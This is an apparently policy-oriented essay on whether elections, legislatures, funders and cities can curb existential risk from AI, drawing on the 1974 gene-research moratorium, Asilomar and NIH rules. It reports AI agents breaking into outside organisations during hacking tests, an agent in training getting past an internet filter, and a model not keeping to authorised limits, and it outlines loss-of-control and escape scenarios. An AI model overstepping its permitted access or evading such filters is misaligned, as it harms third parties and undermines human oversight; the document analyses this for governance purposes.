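# Whether existing political institutions can respond to existential risk from AI

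## What the question is and how to judge an answer

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. When researchers apply the term to artificial intelligence, they mostly have in mind loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Loss of control need not end in extinction. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the start of a range of possible catastrophes that extends to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity.

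The question is whether existing political institutions (voters, legislatures, agencies, courts, states and cities) can lower existential risk from AI. Most of the evidence is American because most of the companies that train the most capable models, which recent laws call "frontier developers", are American.

### Why some researchers expect disaster and others do not

The basic argument rests on two ideas, which a winter 2025 essay in New Humanist explains plainly. The first is misalignment, meaning that the goals of a very capable AI system may differ from those of the people who built it. The second is instrumental convergence, meaning that more resources and fewer obstacles would help the system reach its goal, whatever that goal is, and humans could be both a resource and an obstacle. Neither idea requires the system to be malicious or conscious, but both require it to be far more capable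 than people, and nobody has built such a system.

Chan and colleagues offer the most developed account of how such a system might arrive soon. AI companies already use AI systems for part of the research that produces the next systems. Better systems can do more of that research, which should produce even better ones. If this loop runs fast enough, years of progress happen in months or less, which Chan and colleagues call an intelligence explosion.

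Whether the loop speeds up or fizzles depends largely on *r*, the returns to research effort. New discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, while the automated workforce keeps growing. If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the growing workforce and progress fades. If *r* is exactly 1, the two cancel out and progress continues at the same rate. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays there. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r*, which are between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. At those values, with research fully automated and no other bottleneck, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks.

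That is a lot to conclude from limited data and a stylised model, as the authors acknowledge. The evidence on computing power is also mixed. If research experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow, the available data suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion.

Fast progress could lead to loss of control. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice a fault and less of the expertise to fix it. A misaligned system could then corrupt the development of its successors, or escape the environment meant to confine it and keep running on computers its operators do not control.

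Yann LeCun rejects nearly all of this. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both signed the paper by Chan and colleagues. In an interview for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he called AI executives' public warnings destructive and attributed much of the alarm to the influence of effective altruism, a philosophical movement with a long interest in AI risk. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports more of his technical reasons, which he gave in Seoul on 12 October. He said current AI mostly replays knowledge humanity has already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. He argued that no superhuman system will appear overnight, because progress comes gradually and in many separate fields. He also said that, with proper safety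 standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

The argument that progress will be gradual matters most, because the case for alarm depends heavily on speed. But LeCun's exceptions for mathematics and programming are a problem for his argument. AI research is largely work on software, so a system that is strong in those two fields and weak elsewhere is roughly what it would take to start the feedback loop.

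Probability estimates do not settle the matter. In a 2023 survey of AI experts that a New Humanist essay cites, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that superintelligence, if anyone achieved it, would cause extinction or permanent human disempowerment within 100 years. In the same essay, Hinton puts the risk at 10 per cent within 30 years without strong regulation, and LeCun puts it below the odds of an asteroid strike. There are no past cases to check these figures against, so they are best read as a measure of how worried informed people are, which plainly varies.

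### How the question became political in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability went beyond their task and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. LeCun told Forlini that the incident was "totally preventable" and that OpenAI had badly designed its sandboxes, the sealed environments for such tests. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, also held OpenAI's management responsible. If they are right, the incident is still a political matter, because a leading company's failure to do competent engineering is a fairly ordinary argument for outside inspection. Even someone who dismisses the risk of extinction could accept that argument.

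Early in September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote in a post that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, the post drew more than 125 million views. Coxon had worked for about three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, mainly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He left before his Anthropic shares vested, so he had no stake in promoting the company. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he worried about what the pressure to race would do later.

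International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly confirmed Coxon's account of what staff believe and put his own estimate of AI killing all humans within a decade at above 10 per cent. Both men added that current models pose no threat of extinction. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, replied to Coxon in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). Marcus sensibly accepts Coxon's account of what people inside the two companies think without accepting the forecast. He thinks AI already does real harm and that constant talk of the end of the world has made things worse.

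The paper by Chan and colleagues followed on 28 September. Its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. All three signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), so their companies are not bound by it. A summary by the research organisation GovAI, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, lists the measures that Chan and colleagues want governments to consider: auditors inside the companies, compulsory reporting on how far AI has automated AI research, a limit on how fast capabilities grow, the option to shut down dangerous experiments, and emergency plans for a loss of control.

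When these proposals appeared, the United States had few institutions equipped to act on them. Scripps News' *'Gambling with our lives'* described a Congress so far unwilling to rein in the technology, a federal administration working to undermine state rules, and companies that largely police themselves.

### Three kinds of institution

Democratic institutions are those through which the public acts directly or speaks for itself, mainly elections and public hearings. Legislatures, agencies, courts and public funders of research are institutions in a narrower sense, as standing bodies with legal powers or money. States, counties and cities are subsidiary institutions because they sit below the national government. These categories overlap. For example, a city council is elected, holds hearings and passes binding local law.

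A means of control is a way for one of these bodies to change what a developer does by granting, withholding, requiring or punishing something. Examples include research grants, building permits and fines.

Subsidiarity is the principle that a matter should go to the lowest level of government able to handle it well. The standard objection in the case of AI is that a worldwide risk calls for the highest level of government there is. A system that escapes control in one place endangers people everywhere, and a developer that dislikes one city's rules can move to another.

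Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, traces this objection to Bertrand Russell, who argued after the Second World War that humanity could survive its own science only under a world government with a monopoly on military force. The philosopher Nick Bostrom revived the idea in 2019, comparing the invention of new technologies to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. None has been drawn so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck. The solution he describes involves much stronger surveillance and a global authority capable of decisive action, though he concedes that such a system might not be desirable all things considered.

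Sundaram replies that a world authority and leaving science alone are not the only options, because governance in practice has many layers. International law, national law, professional norms and private standards all shape what scientists do. This description seems right, but it only partly meets the objection, since many layers can still leave a gap. The wording of the principle gives a better answer. It requires that a level be "able to handle it well", and for some tasks only a national government or a treaty could meet that condition. Other tasks may suit a lower level. California, for example, has leverage over the several frontier developers headquartered there that most national governments lack.

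### Five tests

Later sections apply the same five tests to each means of control. The tests were devised for this report and do not come from any statute or earlier study.

- Coverage: does it reach every relevant developer? The safety rules that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued for gene research in 1976 were a condition of its grants, so a company without a grant fell outside them.
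- Information: does the public body know what is happening? Existing reporting laws, Chan and colleagues find, either cover AI companies' internal research poorly or do not specify what the companies must measure.
- Force: can it compel? When an open letter in 2023 called for a pause on large AI experiments, developers carried on, including many who had signed it.
- Speed: can it act in time? Legal safeguards can take years to set up, and an intelligence explosion might take months.
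- Aim: does it address existential risk or a different harm? China's 2025 requirement that companies label AI-generated content helps people trace a fake video and does nothing to keep a system under control.

A measure could pass all five tests and still be a bad idea. Chan and colleagues warn that a government with the power to slow AI research might slow every company except one it favours. New Humanist worries more broadly that frightened legislatures will pass emergency laws that outlast the fear. It recommends laws that people can debate in public, challenge in court and reverse, all of which takes time. So a measure that does better on the test of speed may do harm that none of the five tests would detect.

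### Why genetic research is the usual comparison

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Some of them feared that altered microbes might spread disease. They paused certain experiments in 1974 and met the following year at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. Their recommendations became the basis of official rules. At the time of the pause nobody had been harmed, and the scientists had no firm evidence that anyone would be.

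People who worry about a new technology keep going back to Asilomar because the scientists there acted on a suspicion. Sundaram recounts that advocates have invoked the conference for nanotechnology and geoengineering, and that in 2017 AI researchers met at the same venue to draw up 23 principles. She also reports the criticism that the conference brought together some 150 molecular biologists, a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist, and left biological warfare and gene therapy off the agenda. According to the historian Charles Weiner, the scientists defined the problem as technical and solved it by technical means.

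*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares four technologies whose rules people have proposed as models for AI. The table gives its main findings.

| Technology | Is it dangerous? | Does it have military as well as civilian uses? | Is it hard for newcomers to develop? | Are there physical things to control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
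| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less and less | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gene research | Yes | Not at the time of Asilomar | No | Yes |

According to Vermeer, AI and genetic engineering share three features. Private actors lead development but look to national and international bodies for guiding principles. Researchers in the field often point out the dangers themselves. Both fields also attract heavy investment and worldwide interest because people expect enormous benefits. The comparisons about private leadership and investment fit recent work on editing human embryos better than they fit the 1970s, when university laboratories ran the disputed experiments.

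AI differs from recombinant DNA in serious ways. It has military uses, which recombinant DNA, on his reading, did not. Gene research nearly always involves cell cultures or human subjects, which inspectors can find and existing law already covered. The end products of AI development are code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which anyone who holds them can copy. Biologists also broadly agreed that the risks of gene research were real, even when they argued over what to do, while AI researchers have no such broad agreement about the risks of AI.

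Vermeer's choice of model depends on the kind of AI. He uses genetic engineering as the model for AI that is dangerous but cheap to build, and nuclear technology for AI that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on hardware that authorities can monitor. Frontier development today is closer to the expensive kind. According to Chan and colleagues, the leading companies are investing more, as a share of US national income, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Judged by cost, genetic engineering may therefore be the wrong precedent for the companies that matter most. It is still the better precedent for judging ordinary political institutions, because scientists, a civilian funding agency and city councils all helped write its rules, whereas national governments kept nuclear technology largely to themselves.

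The lack of agreement is harder to overcome. Vermeer concluded that a moratorium on AI research was unlikely to succeed without consensus on the risks, but added that an incident that made the public starkly aware of catastrophic danger might change that. When the Hugging Face break-in happened two years later, researchers disagreed about what it showed. Chan and colleagues saw it as a sign of how AI systems could escape human control, while LeCun thought it showed that OpenAI builds bad sandboxes.

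## Voluntary pauses by scientists and by AI companies

A voluntary pause is a decision to stop risky work for a while when no law requires it. Such a pause is not strictly a means of control, since no public body imposes it, but governments would have much less to do if developers reliably stopped on their own when their work became dangerous. Biologists did roughly that in 1974. AI companies paused parts of their work several times in 2026, on quite different terms.

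### How biologists stopped in 1974

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a doctoral student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer class at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory that she planned to put genes from SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 is a virus that causes cancer in animals, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the class, urged Berg to stop the experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Berg saw no real danger at first, while Mertz told him she would not continue her original project. Berg then talked to colleagues and put the experiment on hold.

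One laboratory's restraint had little effect once the technique became easy. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, a biochemist at the University of California, San Francisco, told a conference about a much simpler way to join DNA from any two organisms. The scientists there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards and, by a smaller majority, to make their request public. The Academy put Berg in charge of a committee. By then, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, researchers were requesting plasmids, the small loops of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. Some planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment Berg had given up. In April 1974 the committee met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and decided to ask everyone to stop.

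The request appeared in the journal Science on 26 July 1974 with eleven signatures. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- Type 1: building new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, where those bacteria had neither already. New combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics also counted, unless they already existed in nature.
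- Type 2: joining DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

Animal cells often contain sequences that also occur in tumour viruses, so the signatories asked scientists to think carefully before joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA, though not to stop. They also asked the NIH director to consider setting up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

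The committee deliberately kept its request narrow. Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference* that it limited the list partly to improve the chance that other scientists would accept it. Several signatories, including Boyer and the Stanford geneticist Stanley Cohen, had built recombinant molecules themselves, so the pause they asked of their rivals would also restrict their own work.

Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium, the first voluntary one in the history of science. Grace comes to the same conclusion, based partly on Berg's recollection. Nobody enforced the pause, so some caution about "everyone" is reasonable, but neither source reports a breach.

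### What Asilomar decided and who was missing

The promised meeting opened at Asilomar on 24 February 1975, seven months after the letter. *Money and murder* (Cobb 2025) reports that most of the scientists were American and that representatives of companies and government agencies also attended, along with 16 journalists. According to the history *Asilomar Goes Underground*, the question by then was under what conditions the work should proceed, and no longer whether it should. Some scientists who were not at Asilomar disagreed with that starting point.

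That June, the organisers published the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975). They said that most of the work should go ahead, provided the level of containment matched the estimated risk, and they described four levels.

| Level of risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
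| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not ordinarily exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted entry, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or birds into bacteria | Gloves, negative air pressure, host bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Extending the antibiotic resistance of a virulent human pathogen | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested hosts |

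Part of the pause stayed in place. Berg and colleagues said that nobody should yet clone DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, clone toxin genes, or grow more than 10 litres of any culture that could make harmful products. For everything else, they called for precautions that would be strictest at the start and change with the evidence.

Participants were able to agree largely because they realised that they could breed bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Berg and colleagues expected this to improve safety "by many orders of magnitude". Biologists could then continue their experiments and still claim to have dealt with the danger. Scientists did develop such bacteria, but according to Grace these were hardier than their designers had believed.

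The consensus was real but not entirely spontaneous. The organisers expected no agreement, so they planned to present the recommendations as their own statement, without a vote. On the last night a law professor, Roger Dworkin, frightened many participants by explaining what might happen to scientists and their institutions if recombinant DNA harmed someone. The participants then insisted on voting and backed the recommendations overwhelmingly, with Cohen, James Watson and Joshua Lederberg among the few against. Cohen later said that people with contrary views had been afraid to speak. Watson, who had signed the original letter, later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations magazine.

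Critics have had more to say about who was absent from Asilomar. Grace reports complaints that the organisers left out experts in health and environmental science, who might have judged the danger of an escape better than molecular biologists could. Yi adds that the technical debates largely excluded people such as Mertz, who worried as much about the social uses of genetic engineering as about infection. Botelho (2019) writes in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era* that scholars of science and technology have long criticised Asilomar as scientists regulating themselves in isolation.

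### Why the pause held

Recombinant DNA research was a small field, and the astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that this made voluntary agreement easier. He also suspects that fiercer competition would make it harder now. Technical difficulty had little to do with the pause, since scientists could easily have done the work. Berg told Grace that, once his laboratory had found an easier method, making recombinant DNA could have been a high-school experiment, with every ingredient on sale.

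Nearly all of them also depended on the NIH, which provided most of the funding for such research in the United States. But Grace points out that scientists complied with the moratorium even though no funder enforced it. The NIH's funding therefore explains the pause less well than it explains why scientists later obeyed the safety rules attached to its grants.

Commercial interests were weak but present in 1974. Stanford filed for a patent on the basic techniques that November, in the middle of the pause, and Yi notes that Berg already knew about the effort. Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in 1976, and scientists at his university broke the post-Asilomar rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. Restraint had lasted seven months while the rewards were distant, but it was less dependable once scientists were racing for them.

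Grace found that companies followed the NIH's rules voluntarily and more rigorously than most universities did, since they had strong reasons to comply and more money to spend on safety. Berg thinks commercial prospects later helped to end Congress's interest in banning the research. He advises publicly funded scientists to ally with the public before commercial interests become involved.

Many scientists also feared legislation and wanted to restrain themselves before outsiders did it for them, according to what both participants and critics told Grace or wrote elsewhere. Dworkin's talk on liability made them fear being held personally liable as well. Cheating would probably have gained a scientist little, because academic biologists work largely for published credit, and publishing a deferred experiment would have revealed that the scientist had broken the pause.

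### Whether it counts as a success

The pause is hard to evaluate because the danger that worried the biologists turned out to be almost non-existent. It achieved its organisers' immediate aims, which were for scientists to stop, meet and agree on precautions. Laboratory safety also improved at a time when many people with no training in handling microbes were entering the field. These results do not prove that the precautions would have prevented a disaster if the danger had been real.

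Grace therefore considers what would have happened if the danger had been real. Suppose a harmful organism escapes about once a month and better procedures halve the chance. If the organism causes stomach aches, the procedures remove half the harm. If the first escape would destroy civilisation, they delay the destruction by about a month. So for a risk of extinction, a delay does little good unless people use it to find a way to prevent the escape altogether.

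She is also unsure whether the same scientists would have shut down the field if it had looked far more dangerous. They did put some experiments off-limits, which suggests they might have. But a minority believed on principle that nobody should ever constrain science, and many more badly wanted to get back to work. Scientists also tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. Pollack, who had raised the alarm, said he would probably have explained away his worries if his own research had been at stake.

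Grace wrote her study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with AI risk. MIRI notes that nobody independently checked the study's conclusions, and that the study leaves open whether it was good for society that the conference plausibly averted regulation.

Susan Wright gives a less favourable account in *Molecular Politics* (1994), a history of gene-research policy in the United States and Britain. Like Charles Weiner, she argues that Asilomar treated the problems as technical. She adds that this set the pattern for later policy, with biomedical researchers at the centre of decisions. That suited leading scientists and industry. By the early 1980s governments had dismantled nearly all the controls, although much scientific uncertainty remained. Wright concludes that the evidence alone cannot explain the change and that any explanation must include the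 distribution of power.

According to Berg, scientists made a huge number of recombinant organisms in those same years and nothing serious happened, so the rules were relaxed, as their designers had intended. Several years without an accident are decent evidence about the safety of ordinary experiments but weaker evidence about the risk of rare catastrophes. Nor do they justify leaving the people with most to gain from the research to weigh that risk.

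Wright's comparison with Britain suggests that the choice of participants mattered. The British advisory group included trade-union representatives of laboratory workers, and from 1976 to 1978 British policy differed from American policy. The two policies then converged again because of worries about international competitiveness.

Wright seems correct about the motive, and Grace's evidence supports her. But the wish to keep control probably also helped the pause work, because scientists who wanted legislators to leave them alone had to show that they could stop. A voluntary pause of this kind depends on an outside threat that the participants believe in.

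### What AI companies stopped in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards that the company promises to have in place as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped this pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

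There is a sensible argument for this condition, since the world may be no safer if a careful company stops and a careless one overtakes it. But if every company adopted it, only the leader could ever have to pause, and in a close race nobody would. The rule would therefore not apply when competition was pushing companies to take the most risk. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its report *The end of voluntary pauses*.

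After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the halt lasted two weeks and covered training aimed at deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. The company began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days later.

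At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's September pause went further. On 20 September an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that training run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause other training and testing of its most capable models, along with their use of tools, and would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests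 the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These decisions count against the view that AI companies will never stop for safety. Holding back a finished model is particularly good evidence because it costs a company sales. The pauses were also fast. OpenAI acted within five days of the September incident, whereas biologists took 13 months to publish their letter after the warning at the 1973 conference. The pauses also addressed the right risk, because an agent that escapes its permitted environment is a small case of the loss of control that worries Chan and colleagues.

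The pauses do much worse on the other tests. Each covered one company, and neither rivals nor the government had any power to extend it. The biologists had described the deferred experiments precisely enough for any colleague to recognise a breach, and they ended their pause at a meeting attended by journalists. OpenAI, by contrast, decides for itself which models count as its most capable and when it has enough safeguards. Outsiders could not be sure what had prompted the September pause. The Press Trust of India attributed it to the chatbot incident, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

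Another difference is that biologists stopped before anyone could show harm, while OpenAI and Anthropic stopped after their systems had broken into other organisations' computers. Most industries become safer by learning from accidents, but this only works while the accidents are survivable.

### Whether rivals can agree to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps to turn separate pauses into a shared effort: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on how fast to go, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

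Replies came quickly. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". Two companies had now made a definite promise about evaluators, but Altman and Musk had only expressed agreement about the pace of development. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had held back a model on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

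AI companies share few of the conditions that helped the biologists. There are few leading companies, probably fewer than the laboratories that could have broken the 1974 pause. But they don't depend on a common funder, and the commercial rewards are enormous and immediate. A company can also profit from a model without publishing how it trained it, so it could break a pause without revealing that it had.

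The threat of legislation, which had led scientists to restrain themselves in 1975, was also weak in 2026. Axios reported that by 14 September President Trump had rejected rules for AI on the ground that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president. OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules a few days earlier, but the president's opposition gave its rivals less reason to fear legislation if they did not pause.

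President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

An auditor could still be useful, because outsiders learn about pauses mostly from the companies themselves. Much would depend on what the auditor may see and publish. But none of the accord's three elements is a promise to slow down or stop, and no Chinese developer signed it. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October, according to Gizmodo, he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The new office may give the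 companies someone to answer to, but it does not make their promises enforceable.

A shared pause is harder to sustain than a single company's. Suppose that a pause works only if six companies all keep it, and that each does so with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all six keep it is 0.9^6, or about 0.53. To raise that chance to 0.9, each company would have to keep the pause with a probability of about 0.98.

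The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the companies act independently. If the 1974 pause had depended on 50 laboratories (an invented figure), each with an independent 0.9 chance of keeping it, it would have had about one chance in 200 of holding. It did hold, so either each laboratory's chance was far higher than 0.9 or, more plausibly, the laboratories influenced one another. Companies also watch each other. If each still has a 0.9 chance of keeping the pause, this influence could put the chance that all of them keep it anywhere between 0.4, if no two companies ever break it together, and 0.9, if they always all keep it or all break it.

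The 0.9 can also change. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work in August for their own reasons, without any agreement, and a company that has just had a serious accident may be close to certain to pause for a while. The same company might be much less reliable three months later if it suspected a rival had secretly resumed. Evaluators inside each company could ease that suspicion if they were free to tell the other companies what they saw.

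## Safety rules attached to government money

Enforceable rules replaced the biologists' 1974 pause on 23 June 1976, when the NIH issued its Guidelines for recombinant DNA research. The guidelines applied from that day to the agency's own laboratories, its grantees and its contractors (NIH, 1976), and a scientist who broke them could lose a grant.

Congress had passed no law telling the NIH to regulate. Bloomfield argues in *The Republic of Science Grants* that the agency became a regulator by choosing what to fund and on what terms. This method suited biology because academic scientists depended heavily on the agency's money.

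The NIH also acted quickly. Its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met within a day of the end of the Asilomar conference and adopted the conference's recommendations as interim rules. The permanent rules, which were stricter, took another 16 months. Federal law normally calls for an environmental review before a decision of this kind, but Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, issued the permanent rules first and ordered the review afterwards. According to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), he thought a dangerous organism was more likely to escape while there were no rules.

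### How the Guidelines sorted experiments

The Guidelines banned some experiments for the time being and set precautions for the rest. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) lists the banned experiments. They included those Asilomar had already ruled out, such as cloning the genes for powerful toxins, as well as work likely to make a plant disease more virulent and the release of any recombinant organism into the environment.

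Every permitted experiment needed two kinds of containment. Physical containment meant keeping organisms inside the laboratory. It had four levels, following Asilomar's pattern, and ranged from P1, the ordinary practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

Biological containment meant using organisms that would survive poorly outside the laboratory. The lowest level, EK1, used a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* called K-12, with approved plasmids or viruses to carry the foreign DNA. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the bacteria or the carrier until no more than about one in 100 million bacteria could preserve the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 was an EK2 system after further tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

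The two barriers were meant to back each other up. Suppose a laboratory lets one bacterium in a million escape (an invented figure) and the foreign DNA survives in one escaped bacterium in 100 million. If the two failures are independent, only one bacterium in 100 trillion gets past both barriers.

Another reason for confidence was that foreign DNA usually slows a bacterium's growth, and faster-growing bacteria displace slower ones. The NIH calculated that if a new organism made up 90 per cent of a population but grew 10 per cent more slowly than its natural counterpart, its share would fall to one in a million after 207 generations, or little more than a week if the bacteria divided every hour.

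The required levels depended mainly on where the DNA came from. The table gives examples for "shotgun" experiments, in which scientists insert random fragments of an organism's whole DNA and so do not know which genes they are moving.

| Source of the DNA | Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|---|
| Low-hazard bacteria that exchange genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 | EK1 |
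| Harmless plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
| Birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Mammals other than primates | P3 | EK2 |
| Primates | P3 or P4 | EK3 with P3, EK2 with P4 |

Primate DNA required the strictest containment because it was the most likely to carry viruses or genes that could affect people. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so in practice only the few P4 laboratories could do these experiments. Scientists could also use lower containment levels if they knew more about their material. For example, if a fragment of bird DNA was 99 per cent pure and free of harmful genes, the laboratory could drop one step, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1.

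### One experiment from application to approval

In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) cloned the gene for rat insulin, the first mammalian gene ever cloned. The Guidelines required several parties to review such an experiment.

The lead scientist classified the experiment first. Rat DNA was not on the banned list and counted as non-primate mammal DNA, so the work needed P3 and EK2 unless the DNA was highly purified. The grant application had to include an estimate of the hazard, a description of the precautions and a certification that the laboratory had suitable facilities and training. A biohazard committee at the university could inspect the laboratory and vouch for it. The application then went to an NIH study section, a panel of scientists that ranks proposals by merit, and the panel checked the hazard estimate as part of its ordinary review. If the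 panel and the applicant could not agree, the dispute went to the Advisory Committee or to the NIH office that served it.

An EK2 system also needed its own approval. Its designers sent test data to the Advisory Committee, the committee made a recommendation, and the NIH director certified the system for use.

That last step, certification by the director, caused trouble in 1977. In January the committee provisionally approved a new plasmid, pBR322, which the director had not yet certified. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, recounts that news of the approval travelled by telephone from Miami to one UCSF laboratory and from there to Axel Ullrich, who had been in the country for six months. Ullrich did not realise that approval and certification were different, and he started work. He learned of the mistake at a laboratory meeting on 4 February, but by 2 March he had confirmed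 that he had the gene. On 19 March, after his head of department had spoken to a deputy director of the NIH, he destroyed the bacteria. He then repeated the experiment with a plasmid that the NIH certified on 18 April.

The laboratory's directors announced the result at a press conference in May and did not mention the first attempt. The public learned of that attempt in September from a reporter at Science. Inquiries by the university and the NIH ended with "no further action", and in 1995 a judge in a patent case relied on facts that both inquiries had missed.

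The NIH certified pBR322 that July. According to Cook-Deegan, the plasmid Ullrich had to use instead was technically inferior and less safe, so following the rule made the experiment slightly riskier. The danger was tiny either way. The case suggests that the NIH had little direct knowledge of what laboratories were doing. Its recombinant DNA office admitted to being "desperately understaffed", and it relied on scientists and universities to report their work.

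### What a breach cost

In December 1977 the NIH withheld recombinant DNA funding from Charles Thomas, a biochemist at Harvard Medical School, because it had not received his signed agreement to follow its safety guidelines by the 15 November deadline. Thomas had sat on the committee that wrote the guidelines and said openly that he thought the dangers were imaginary. Dahl (1977), in *NIH Withholds DNA Research Funds From Professor Who Filed Late Form*, reported that Thomas had given the form to Harvard on 2 November and that it reached the NIH five weeks later. The agency looked into the matter only after the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, asked it to. Investigators eventually found nothing wrong with how his laboratory worked, but he had gone five months without the money.

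In the most serious case, in July 1980, Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He had no permission from UCLA or the NIH. A university committee had been considering a related proposal of his for a year and later rejected it. The NIH withheld $162,283 from one grant and attached conditions to the others. Cline resigned as head of his department. The health department's appeals board upheld the NIH's decision in DAB (1982) and did not accept his claim that nobody had been harmed as a defense.

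By then the Guidelines covered all recombinant DNA research at any institution that took NIH support for such work, including experiments the NIH didn't pay for. Cline had used non-federal university money for much of his work. A university couldn't keep its grants and run a second laboratory under looser rules, so the NIH controlled a good deal of research that it did not fund.

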